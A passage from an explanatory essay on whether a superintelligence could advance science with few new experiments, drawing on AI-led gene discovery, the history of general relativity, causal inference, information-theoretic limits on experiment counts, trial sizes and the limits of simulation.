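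The balloon is a good example of an invention held back by a missing idea, although an ancient inventor would also have needed a rich patron to pay for the cloth. The microscope is different because it is a way of getting new evidence. A clever enough Assyrian might have thought of building one, but would still have had to look through it to learn that living things consist of cells. Biology might then have started two thousand years earlier, so a shortage of ideas can also cause a shortage of data.

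### An enzyme system in a database

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had made a discovery of this kind in DNA databases. Anthropic notes in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that several of the most useful tools in biology, including CRISPR, began with a scientist noticing something odd in nature. The company's new biology group wanted to see whether Claude could notice such things too. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an ordinary search program sorts sequences by features its designers chose in advance, so it misses anything they did not think of. An expert might spot the anomaly, but the databases have grown far too large for experts to read.

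*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the group asked AI agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The group gave the agents a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent was reading raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria when it wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". A row of evenly spaced repeats lay beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The repeats resembled those in CRISPR, but the genes that normally accompany CRISPR were missing.

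In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, the biologist Lucas Harrington objected that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery comes from working out what the system does. The system's function was still unknown in early October.

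There is also a dispute about who found it first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's own. One member, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations, which the company denies. In October he told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding", though he did not allege deliberate copying. If Claude had drawn on his work, the episode would be poor evidence of what AI agents can notice for themselves. It would still support premise 3 a little, since the pattern was in the database either way. The function apparently wasn't in the database, or at least nobody has managed to work it out from the sequence.

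### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, made an extreme claim about how little evidence a superintelligence would need. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, humanity receives a slow series of pictures from outside its universe and works out a good deal about the senders' physics from the first few. Yudkowsky then claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky adds that it might not be the machine's leading hypothesis at that point.

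The amount of information does not rule this out. Three frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, contain about 22 million bits, and the equations of general relativity fit on a single page. In one study described in *Think Twice*, half the participants needed only about 168 bits, a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, to recognise Napoleon. But they already knew what he looked like, so they only had to pick him out from the faces they remembered. A machine that had seen only an apple would have no such memories.

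The best-known reply is by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, argues that most of the bits in a video are irrelevant to gravity, just as a 400-megapixel camera records almost nothing with its lens cap on. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, so two apples should too. For two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, the force is

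F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

which titotal rounds to 2 × 10⁻¹². If nothing else acted on them, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger.

A webcam would therefore show the apples falling side by side towards the ground, not towards each other. To explain this by Newton's law, the machine would have to suppose that something outside the picture was about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a room, but he needed balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The machine also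 could not assume that the video was real. The pictures of an apple and of grass in titotal's post came from computer graphics projects whose code contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Programs have found physical laws in data under easier conditions. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University described a program that recovered conservation laws from recordings of pendulums and other simple devices. But they had chosen the devices, decided which motions to track and told the program to look for quantities that stay constant. Making such choices was a large part of what physicists before Newton had failed to do.

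Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he only claimed a superintelligence would consider the hypothesis, not that it would confirm it. titotal accepts that a superintelligence might write down the equations while playing with mathematics. Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces some sixty years before Einstein used it. But titotal objects that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the frames give the machine knowledge it can use.

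The comparison with a monkey understates what the machine could do. One of the rival explanations, the accelerating spaceship, is close to the idea Einstein started from, that somebody in a closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration. A machine that saw different objects fall at the same rate might reason in a similar way. But Einstein also relied on his earlier theory of special relativity, which grew out of decades of experiments on electricity, magnetism and light, and webcam footage of an apple would not supply those results.

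Bayes' rule makes precise the difference between considering a theory and confirming it. The odds between two theories after an observation are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities the two theories gave that observation. For an apple that falls one metre, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by roughly a billionth of a metre, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. Both theories therefore give the video practically the same probability, and the ratio is practically 1. If the machine started out favouring Newton's theory by a thousand to one because it is simpler, it would still favour it by a thousand to one after a thousand hours of falling apples.

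### Mercury's orbit and the eclipse of 1919

Physicists did have older evidence that could distinguish the two theories. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets explains about 531 arcseconds of this shift. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported an unexplained remainder of 38 arcseconds, which later astronomers corrected to 43.

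Le Verrier thought that an undiscovered planet, later called Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. This was a reasonable guess because he had predicted Neptune's position in 1846 from similar irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested instead that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016, not exactly 2. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the available evidence fits more than one theory. A superintelligence could have listed the rival explanations much faster than astronomers did, but it could not have worked out which was right from the unexplained part of Mercury's motion alone.

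In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's motion that Newtonian gravity had left unexplained. Le Verrier and Hall had each adjusted something to match this motion, but Einstein's theory had nothing to adjust. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concludes that the theory was clearly correct before anyone tested it on new data. It argues that scientists insist on new observations because people are prone to hindsight and confirmation bias and sometimes cheat, and that a careful reasoner would not need that rule.

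The logic is sound, because old data can support a theory as well as new data can, provided nobody built the theory to fit them. But *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* simplifies the history. The supplement gives the wait for a test on new data as eight years, which is right only if one counts from 1911. Einstein had not finished the theory by then, and he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by only about half the amount he calculated in 1915. Rain spoiled an attempt to measure the bending in 1912, and war spoiled another in 1914. If either had succeeded, astronomers might have announced that he was wrong.

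Einstein could have seen from existing evidence that something was wrong with an early draft of general relativity. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that the draft gave 18 arcseconds per century for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, instead of the observed 43, but Einstein kept it for two more years. A better reasoner might have dropped it in an afternoon. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares more than their own version of the story does, because the delay came from Einstein's reasoning and not from a lack of data.

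The eclipse of May 29, 1919 tested how gravity affects light, which Mercury's orbit does not show directly. If light falls as matter does in Newton's theory, starlight that grazes the Sun should bend by 0.87 arcseconds. General relativity predicts 1.75. Two expeditions organised by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington measured about 1.98 in Brazil and 1.61 on the island of Príncipe. A second telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but the astronomers set that result aside because the images were blurred. The eclipse therefore counted against explanations such as Vulcan, which accounted for Mercury's orbit but gave no reason for light to bend more than Newton's theory allowed. The results changed little for anyone already convinced of general relativity by Mercury's orbit.

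Erwin Freundlich, an astronomer in Berlin, looked for the bending of starlight in older eclipse plates, which Lick Observatory in California had made while searching for Vulcan, a supposed planet. Because the plates were made for that search, they lacked what he needed to measure such small shifts in the positions of stars.

### The same records, opposite advice

Astronomers learned a lot about how planets move without doing experiments, because planets travel through nearly empty space and one force, gravity, dominates their motion. In medicine, thousands of things vary together, and many of them affect both what people do and how healthy they are. This makes it hard to tell whether one thing causes another using only data collected without an experiment.

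Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 people that show only whether each person took a certain pill and whether they were healthy a year later. Of the 500 who took it, 400 were healthy, compared with 200 of the 500 who did not. One explanation is that the pill works and the two groups were otherwise alike. In that case, 80% of people would be healthy if everybody took the pill, and 40% if nobody did.

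Another explanation is that the pill is harmful but robust people like taking it. Imagine that half of the 1,000 people are robust and all take the pill, while the other half are frail and none do. Of the robust people, 80% stay healthy with the pill, and 90% would without it. Of the frail people, 40% stay healthy without the pill, and only 30% would with it. The insurer would have the same records. But if everybody took the pill, 55% would stay healthy (the average of 80% and 30%). If nobody took it, 65% would (the average of 90% and 40%).

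| | Healthy among takers, in the records | Healthy among non-takers, in the records | Healthy if everybody took it | Healthy if nobody took it | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pill works | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% | Take it |
| The pill harms, but robust people take it | 80% | 40% | 55% | 65% | Avoid it |

A superintelligence could think of both explanations, but even a billion of these records would not let it choose between them. A trial that gave the pill to people at random would settle the matter, because robust and frail people would then be equally common in both groups. Records of who was robust could also help, but only if some robust people had skipped the pill and could be compared with those who took it.

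Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022) that this difficulty is almost universal. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they distinguish between questions about which things occur together, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened in a particular case if somebody had acted differently. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every causal system, complete knowledge of which things occur together leaves some questions about interventions open, and complete knowledge of what interventions do leaves some questions about particular cases open. For example, if half of all patients would recover with a drug and half would recover without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure some patients and stop just as many others from recovering. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random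 has zero probability of being an exception.

The theorem applies only when no assumptions are added to the data. A researcher who already knows part of the causal structure can often work out the rest from passive data, and a superintelligence might be very good at finding assumptions that are safe to make. Doctors learned in this way that smoking causes lung cancer, without assigning anyone to smoke. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more prone to the disease. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a hidden cause that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of such a cause.

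Weaker effects are harder to identify from existing records. In many studies, women who took hormones after menopause seemed to have about 40% less heart disease than women who did not. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial with more than 16,000 participants, reported 29% more heart disease among those assigned to take oestrogen and progestin. Miguel Hernán and colleagues later reanalysed one of the largest of the earlier studies as though it had been a trial, following each woman from the time she started the hormones. Most of the apparent protection disappeared, and the data from the first two years suggested a higher risk. So better analysis of existing records could have got much closer to the truth. But Hernán's team knew what the trial had found, and without that result they would have had less reason to trust their analysis over the earlier ones.

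Existing evidence also includes the results of past experiments. A superintelligence could combine millions of these, and might not need another trial where they bear on a new question. But an experiment on mice, or on 60-year-olds over five years, shows what happened to those mice or those people, and applying the result to anyone else requires further assumptions. If those assumptions are in doubt, somebody has to run another experiment, and how many they need depends on how well they choose them.

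Existing evidence has not been enough to show whether the diabetes drug metformin slows ageing in people, as some researchers hope. It lengthens the lives of worms and, in some experiments, of mice. In 2014 a British study found that people with diabetes who took it outlived similar people without diabetes. But the study stopped counting patients once they moved on to other treatments, and these patients' diabetes was often getting worse. A later Danish study did not find the advantage. Researchers have proposed a trial that would give metformin to several thousand older people without diabetes and follow them for about six years.

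## How many experiments are needed

An ideal reasoner might need only a few new experiments to answer a question that existing evidence leaves open. This is consistent with Premise 3, under which a superintelligence would need some new evidence, but only a little. Information theory sets a surprisingly low minimum on the number of experiments.

### Ten results for a thousand hypotheses

Suppose a scientist has 1,000 hypotheses about why a crop is failing. She considers them equally likely and knows that exactly one is true. Each of her experiments gives a yes or a no. One experiment can sort the hypotheses into two groups, two experiments into four, and T experiments into 2ᵀ. To tell all the hypotheses apart, she needs 1,000 groups. Nine experiments can produce only 512 and ten can produce 1,024, so she needs at least ten experiments. In general, it takes at least log₂(N) yes-or-no results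 to tell N equally likely hypotheses apart, where log₂(N) is the number of times one must halve N to get down to one. A result that was equally likely to be yes or no provides one bit of information, so she needs about ten bits to identify the true hypothesis.

Greater intelligence can't lower this minimum, which depends on the number of possible results, not on how anyone reasons about them. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) shows that a reasoner who stops early, after T results, has at most a 2ᵀ/N chance of naming the right hypothesis. After five experiments on the crop, even a superintelligence would be right at most 32 times in 1,000.

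But the minimum grows very slowly with the number of hypotheses, which supports the enthusiasts' case. A million hypotheses take 20 results and a billion take 30. The scientist can manage with ten experiments only if each one splits the remaining hypotheses in half. If she can test only one hypothesis at a time, she may need 999. A superintelligence could save many experiments by inventing ones that split the remaining hypotheses evenly.

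Prior knowledge lowers the number further. If earlier research has ruled out all but eight of the hypotheses, three experiments are enough. Knowing that one hypothesis is likelier than the others also helps. Suppose one has a 50% chance of being true and the other 999 share the rest equally. If she tests that one first, she finishes after one experiment half of the time and needs up to ten more the other half, so she needs about six on average.

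More detailed measurements also reduce the number of experiments needed. An instrument with ten distinguishable readings could tell 1,000 hypotheses apart in three experiments, and an instrument with 1,000 readings could do it in a single experiment. But this works only if the hypotheses predict noticeably different readings. Newton's and Einstein's theories, for example, predict no noticeable difference in a webcam video of a falling apple.

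### Choosing the most informative experiment

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to compare experiments when the aim is to gain knowledge and not to reach a decision. An experimenter's uncertainty is H = −Σ p log₂(p), where p is the probability of each hypothesis and the sum runs over all of them. The value of an experiment is the amount by which she expects it to reduce H:

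expected information gain = H before the experiment − average H after it.

For the crop, H starts at 9.97 bits. An experiment that splits the hypotheses in half has an expected gain of one bit, nearly 90 times the 0.011 bits expected from testing a single hypothesis. The single test gains so little because it will almost certainly come out negative, as she already expected.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers apply this idea today. For each possible experiment, a program simulates the results, calculates how much each would reduce uncertainty, and takes the average. It then runs the experiment with the highest average, updates its probabilities with the result, and starts again. The heavy computation has often kept scientists from using the method, but it would be much less of a problem for a superintelligence with plenty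 of compute.

Finding out what each hypothesis predicts can take more work than the experiments that test it. In *ProbeAudit*, Guo (2026) had simple diagnostic programs identify which of six versions of a machine-learning program, such as one trained on partly wrong labels, they had been given. They did this by making changes and retraining. A diagnostic program that chose the changes whose predicted results differed most among the six versions needed 2.60 experiments on average, while one that chose at random needed 3.88. The first was also right slightly more often (94.5% of cases against 91.1%). But both relied on 384 pilot runs that showed how each version responds to each change. A reasoner with a good enough theory of machine learning could have predicted those responses and skipped many of the pilot runs.

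### One round or many

An experimenter can choose each experiment after seeing the last result, or fix the whole set in advance and run it all at once. The first approach, called adaptive design, usually needs fewer experiments but more rounds.

Group testing illustrates the trade-off. In 1943 Robert Dorfman suggested mixing blood samples from many American soldiers and testing the mixture for syphilis. A negative result means that nobody in the pool has syphilis, and a positive result means that at least one person does.

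If exactly one soldier among 1,000 is infected, there is no trade-off between tests and rounds. A doctor could keep halving the group that contains him, which takes ten tests in ten rounds. Or she could number the soldiers from 0 to 999 in binary, using ten digits for each number, and make one pool for each digit from the soldiers who have a 1 in that place. She can test all ten pools in a single round, and the results give the ten digits of the infected soldier's number.

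With ten infected soldiers this no longer works, because a positive pool does not show which of them made it positive, or how many did. The doctor then has several options, assuming that the tests are perfect and she knows how many soldiers are infected:

| Plan | Tests, at most | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Test everybody separately | 1,000 | 1 |
| Test pools of ten, then everybody in the positive pools (Dorfman's method) | 200 | 2 |
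| Test ten pools of 100, then repeatedly halve each positive pool and test both halves | 150 | 8 |
| Test one pool at a time and choose each in light of the results so far (Frank Hwang's method of 1972) | 84 | up to 84 |

No plan can guarantee an answer with fewer than 78 tests, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten soldiers from 1,000. Adding a second round saves 800 tests, but going from eight rounds to as many as 84 saves only another 66. *Optimal Multistage Group Testing Algorithm for 3 Defectives* (2020) similarly notes that, for large populations with a fixed number of infected people, two rounds are enough to bring the number of tests within a constant factor of the best adaptive method.

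Much of the extra testing that a single round requires comes from demanding certainty. Aldridge and colleagues show that when a fixed design has to be right every time, the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of infected people. If the doctor accepts a small risk of error and infections are rare enough, a good fixed design needs hardly more tests than an adaptive one in a very large population. During the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories that pooled samples mostly used Dorfman's two rounds, partly because PCR tests are slow. A superintelligence with many laboratories could likewise run extra experiments so that it had to wait for fewer rounds.

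### Finding out what causes what

Observation alone often can't show which of two things causes the other, so scientists have to run experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments would identify every causal link among N variables, such as the activity levels of N genes. In each experiment, a scientist randomises some of the variables, which cuts them off from their usual causes, and measures the rest. In the worst case, she needs N − 1 experiments if she can randomise only one variable at a time, but about log₂(N) + 1 if she can randomise any number at once. For 1,024 genes, that means 1,023 experiments in the first case and 11 in the second.

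The reason is much the same as with the single infected soldier. For any two genes, it is enough to have one experiment that randomises exactly one of them and another that randomises neither. The scientist can give each gene a different ten-digit binary number and run one experiment for each of the ten places, randomising the genes that have a 1 in that place. Any two numbers differ in at least one place, so at least one experiment randomises only one gene of the pair. In an eleventh experiment she randomises nothing. The plan doesn't depend on any of the results, so she could run all eleven at once.

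Eberhardt and colleagues assume that no hidden factor influences two of the variables, that there are no feedback loops, and that sample selection does not distort the results. They also assume that the data show perfectly which variables are independent of each other, as if each experiment had an unlimited sample. Cells constantly break these assumptions, because genes regulate each other in loops and biologists do not measure everything that affects them. For systems with hidden causes but no loops, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N experiments are enough if each intervenes on one variable, or 2 log₂(N) if each can intervene on several. With 1,024 genes, the second approach would take only 20 experiments.

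Most of the eleven experiments would also be difficult in practice because they interfere with half of the genes at once. *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments* (2017) considers only single interventions because changing several variables together may not be feasible in some biological experiments. A cell with 512 disrupted genes may die, which would show very little about any one of them. If the scientist can safely randomise only 16 genes at a time, the formula in Eberhardt and colleagues' paper gives 191 experiments. Better tools for intervening in cells could therefore save more experiments than better reasoning about the results.

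### Noise and the size of a trial

Real results are often wrong. If a yes-or-no test gives the wrong answer 11% of the time, each result provides only about half a bit, so the scientist with 1,000 hypotheses would need about 20 results instead of ten.

In medical trials, much of the noise comes from differences between people. Let d be the effect of a drug divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' outcomes vary anyway. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the number of people that a trial with two arms needs. With n people in each arm, chance makes the difference between the two averages vary with a standard deviation of √(2/n). To keep false alarms down to 5%, researchers disregard differences smaller than 1.96 times this amount. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they need the effect to be another 0.84 times this amount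 above the threshold. So

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), which gives n = 15.7/d².

Lehr (1992) rounded this up to 16/d² in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* and recommended that pharmaceutical statisticians memorise it. An effect of d = 0.5 requires about 64 people per arm, and an effect of d = 0.1 requires about 1,600. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. By the same rule, a trial needs 384 people per arm to distinguish a 45% success rate from a 35% one.

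A superintelligence could not change this arithmetic. If a drug's effect is 0.1 and a superintelligence recruits only 64 people per arm, the trial will detect the effect less than one time in ten. But it could change the formula's inputs. Suppose the drug does nothing for four patients in five and has an effect of 0.5 on the other one. The average effect is then 0.1, and a trial that enrolls all patients needs 1,600 people per arm. If the superintelligence could work out from existing genetic data which patients respond, it could test the drug on them alone and need only about 64 per arm. It could also design a stronger drug, which would need a smaller trial.

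Researchers also need fewer patients if they reduce the variation in measured outcomes. If half of the variance comes from a crude measurement, a perfect one would cut the number from 1,600 per arm to 800. A model that predicted half of the variance from patients' medical records would do the same, because researchers could subtract its predictions. They can reduce the number further by giving every patient both treatments, one after the other, and comparing each person's two results. If variation within each person accounts for only a quarter of the total variance, Lehr's version of the rule for such trials gives 400 people in all, compared with 3,200 for two separate arms. The first treatment's effect has to wear off before the second begins, so this design works for a painkiller but not for a vaccine or a drug that slows ageing over decades.

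### How many experiments AI has saved so far

In a self-driving laboratory, software picks the experiments and robots carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected studies that compared such software with a baseline. The baseline needed a median of 6 times as many experiments as the software, and the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 100. Most of the baselines chose experiments at random, which a competent chemist would not do, and most of the studies replayed old data instead of running new experiments.

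The few comparisons with people show more modest gains. In a simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. In another study, 50 expert chemists and a program tried to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, probably because they knew some chemistry and the program knew none. But the program had overtaken them by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. A superintelligence would know chemistry and also search systematically. One laboratory partly combined the two by giving its software the results of a computer simulation beforehand, and found the toughest design for a plastic structure with a tenth as many experiments.

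*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a screen that tested combinations of 206 drugs on 16 cell lines. Software could make useful predictions after seeing about 4% of the roughly 1.4 million possible experiments, which is still more than 50,000. Robots can do that many in parallel on small plates of cells, but nobody could do 50,000 trials on patients.

Software can also lower the cost of each experiment. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) describes an AI agent that predicts the result of an expensive measurement from a cheap one, and uses its uncertainty to decide whether to make the expensive one.

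All of these programs are much less capable than a superintelligence, which could therefore save more than they did. But the programs also had an easier task than most scientists, because people had already decided what to vary and what to measure.

### When the truth is not on the list

The minimum of log₂(N) results assumes that one of the N hypotheses is true. Suppose the crop is dying from a virus that nobody has thought of. The scientist's ten experiments have 1,024 possible series of results, and 1,000 of them match a hypothesis on her list. If the virus makes the results more or less random, they have about a 98% chance of matching one of her hypotheses, and she will then blame the wrong cause. She would need more than the minimum number of experiments to reliably find out that her list was incomplete.

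Rainforth and colleagues warn that choosing experiments by expected information can make this worse. The method accounts for uncertainty about which hypothesis in the model is true, but not for the possibility that the whole model is wrong. If the model is a straight line, for example, the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range, so the method never collects the data from the middle that could reveal a curve.

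Two recent AI models fell into a trap of this kind. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol could discover an equation by choosing two measurements in each of twelve rounds. The true curve had a narrow peak that covered 7% of the range of one variable, and the starting data missed it. Each model had 32 trials. Random measurements would have landed in the peak at least once in 82% of trials, but Claude's did so in 59% and GPT's in 3%. Claude found the right equation in seven trials and GPT in none.

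Both models had first proposed smooth curves that fitted the data. These curves agreed around the hidden peak and differed mostly at one end of the range, so the models tended to measure there. GPT more consistently measured where the curves differed, and it did worse than Claude. But in a larger set of 64 trials, Claude found the equation all ten times it measured at least three points across the peak. It could revise its hypotheses well enough once it had seen data they didn't explain.

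The models could not run code in this experiment, and Cang deliberately hid the peak from them at the start. A superintelligence would presumably know about the trap and set aside some measurements for unexplored regions. A simple rule, to always measure in the middle of the widest gap, reached the peak's region in all 32 trials. However, the variable to search was given in advance for this rule, and filling gaps soon becomes hopeless when there are many variables. If a peak covered 7% of the range of each of five variables, it would take up less than two millionths of the space, and a random search would need about 600,000 experiments on average to hit it once.

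## When a simulation can replace an experiment

A superintelligence might avoid some slow experiments by computing their results, as premise 4 supposes. An ordinary laptop can simulate a thousand years of the planets' motion in under a minute. In his 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly gives three reasons why this won't bring instant progress. First, a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. Second, it slows down as programmers put the detail back, and a complete simulation would be slower than reality. A model of every molecule in a human body, for example, would run slower than the body. Third, somebody has to test every model against the thing it imitates, and the test can go no faster than that thing does. Kelly accepts that simplified simulations can still speed up research by helping researchers pick out the most promising paths.

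He presents the second step as little more than a definition of reality, but for atoms the arithmetic supports it. Atoms vibrate so quickly that a simulation has to recalculate their positions about every two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). To keep up with real molecules, it would have to take 500 trillion steps a second, while a processor's clock ticks a few billion times a second. Extra processors can share the work within a step, but each step has to wait for the one before. Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built solely for such simulations, can simulate a million atoms for roughly a hundred microseconds per day of computing. At that rate, simulating one second of those million atoms would take about 27 years, and a human cell has something like a hundred trillion atoms.

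### When the missing detail matters

The first step is also true, but it weakens premise 4 much less, because a simulation can leave out anything that doesn't affect the answer. When astronomers calculate the planets' positions, they treat Jupiter as little more than a point with a mass and ignore its atoms. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has used such calculations to publish the planets' positions over about 30,000 years.

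Engineers do something similar with bridges. If a beam of length L rests on its two ends and carries a load F in the middle, it sags by

sag = F × L³ / (48 × E × I),

where I depends on the shape of the beam and E is the stiffness of the material. Laboratories find E by pulling on samples of steel. That one number takes the place of everything the atoms in the beam do, and an engineer can try a thousand beams in a second without building any.

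Engineers sometimes leave something important out of a calculation. In November 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, four months after it opened. Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, which the bridge could easily withstand. They ignored how moving air and a moving deck act on each other. This had done no harm on heavier, stiffer bridges, but the new deck was unusually light and slender. Repeating the same calculation, however many times, would not have revealed the mistake.

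Biologists are in a worse position with cells, because they often don't know what they can safely ignore. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published a model of a whole bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. They took more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications. For 79% of the genes, the model correctly predicted whether the bacterium could survive without that gene. Although the model left out nearly all the atoms, it took about ten hours to simulate one cell division, roughly as long as the bacterium takes to divide.

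A model of a patient can be much simpler than that if the question is narrow. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator as a substitute for animal trials of software that controls insulin pumps. The simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, has 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, who consist of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. The equations can show whether the software would let someone's blood sugar fall dangerously low after dinner, but not whether twenty years on the pump would protect that person's eyes. Developers still had to test their pumps on people.

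### Testing a model once and using it many times

*Think Twice* answers only the third step because it replies to Kelly's 2008 post, which did not yet contain the other two. It accepts that a superintelligence would need real experiments to verify its models. But once the superintelligence had verified part of a model, it could run that part millions of times faster than reality and reuse it for other problems. The reply's example is bridge design, which has become routine calculation in this way. The reply also suggests that a superintelligence could run very detailed simulations, find a few thousand general rules in the results, and then use those rules instead of the simulations.

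A simulation can save time when testing it once allows it to be used for many later questions. Suppose it takes two years to verify a model, and researchers then use it to answer a thousand questions that would each have taken a month in the laboratory. If each question depended on the last, so that the experiments couldn't run in parallel, the two years of testing would replace about 83 years of experiments.

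Kelly also overlooks that a model can be tested without a new experiment. A programmer who wants to check a twenty-year forecast can start the model with data from 2006 and compare the result with what happened, if someone kept suitable records. But a model that passes tests on one kind of case may fail on another, as at Tacoma. *Think Twice* says little about how a superintelligence would know that it had moved outside the range where its model holds.

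### Chaos, electrons and unmeasured rates

Some systems are hard to simulate even when scientists know the laws that govern them. In a chaotic system a small error in the starting conditions grows exponentially. An initial error e becomes e × exp(λt) after a time t, where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, so it is good for a time

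T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error).

The horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so even much better measurements extend it only a little. An instrument a million times as precise adds ln(1,000,000)/λ = 13.8/λ to the horizon. An error doubles every 0.69/λ, so the added time is only enough for about 20 doublings.

How long 20 doublings take depends on the system. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, in 100 million years. Measuring the position a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by another 60 million years. Errors in weather forecasts grow much faster. If they doubled every two days, a millionfold improvement would add 40 days, but errors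 on the scale of a thunderstorm double within hours and then spread to larger scales. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measuring the atmosphere ten times as precisely would extend daily forecasts by up to five days.

Chaos limits experiments as well as simulations, so it is a weaker argument for experiments than it may seem. Two real storms that began almost identically would diverge, just as a simulation diverges from a real storm. Many practical questions are about averages, which are often predictable even in a chaotic system. An engineer can calculate the average drag on a wing without tracking each eddy behind it.

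In chemistry the difficulty is the amount of calculation. An exact quantum-mechanical calculation has to assign a number to every possible arrangement of a molecule's electrons. Propane, a gas with three carbon atoms, has 26 electrons, 13 of each of the two kinds of spin. In the coarsest standard description, there are 23 places they can occupy, called orbitals. Thirteen electrons of one spin can fill 23 orbitals in 1,144,066 ways, so the two kinds together have 1,144,066² arrangements, about 1.3 trillion. Hong Gao and colleagues did this calculation in 2024. Butane has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogens, so it has 34 electrons and 30 orbitals, and about 11,000 times as many arrangements. A typical drug molecule has twenty or thirty atoms heavier than hydrogen, compared with four in butane.

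Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular method, density functional theory, works with the density of electrons at each point in space, and its computing time grows only with about the cube of the molecule's size. But nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, which reflects how electrons avoid each other, so chemists use a substitute that is often wrong by a few kilocalories per mole. At body temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in how tightly a drug binds to its target changes the predicted strength of binding tenfold. A superintelligence might find much better approximations, and quantum computers could do some of these calculations without the exponential growth in computing time. But until the calculations are reliably accurate to within about a kilocalorie per mole, chemists will have to mix the drug with its target and measure the binding.

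Faster computers can't supply facts that nobody has measured. Suppose biologists know that a cell contains 100 copies of a protein on average. The cell might make 10 copies an hour and destroy them at a rate of 0.1 per copy per hour, since 10/0.1 = 100. Or it might make 1,000 an hour and destroy them at a rate of 10 per copy per hour, which gives the same average. If a drug stops the cell from making the protein, half of it will be gone in seven hours in the first case and in four minutes in the second. A simulator could model both cases perfectly and still not show which is right. A biologist could find out in an hour by blocking production and counting the copies that remain.

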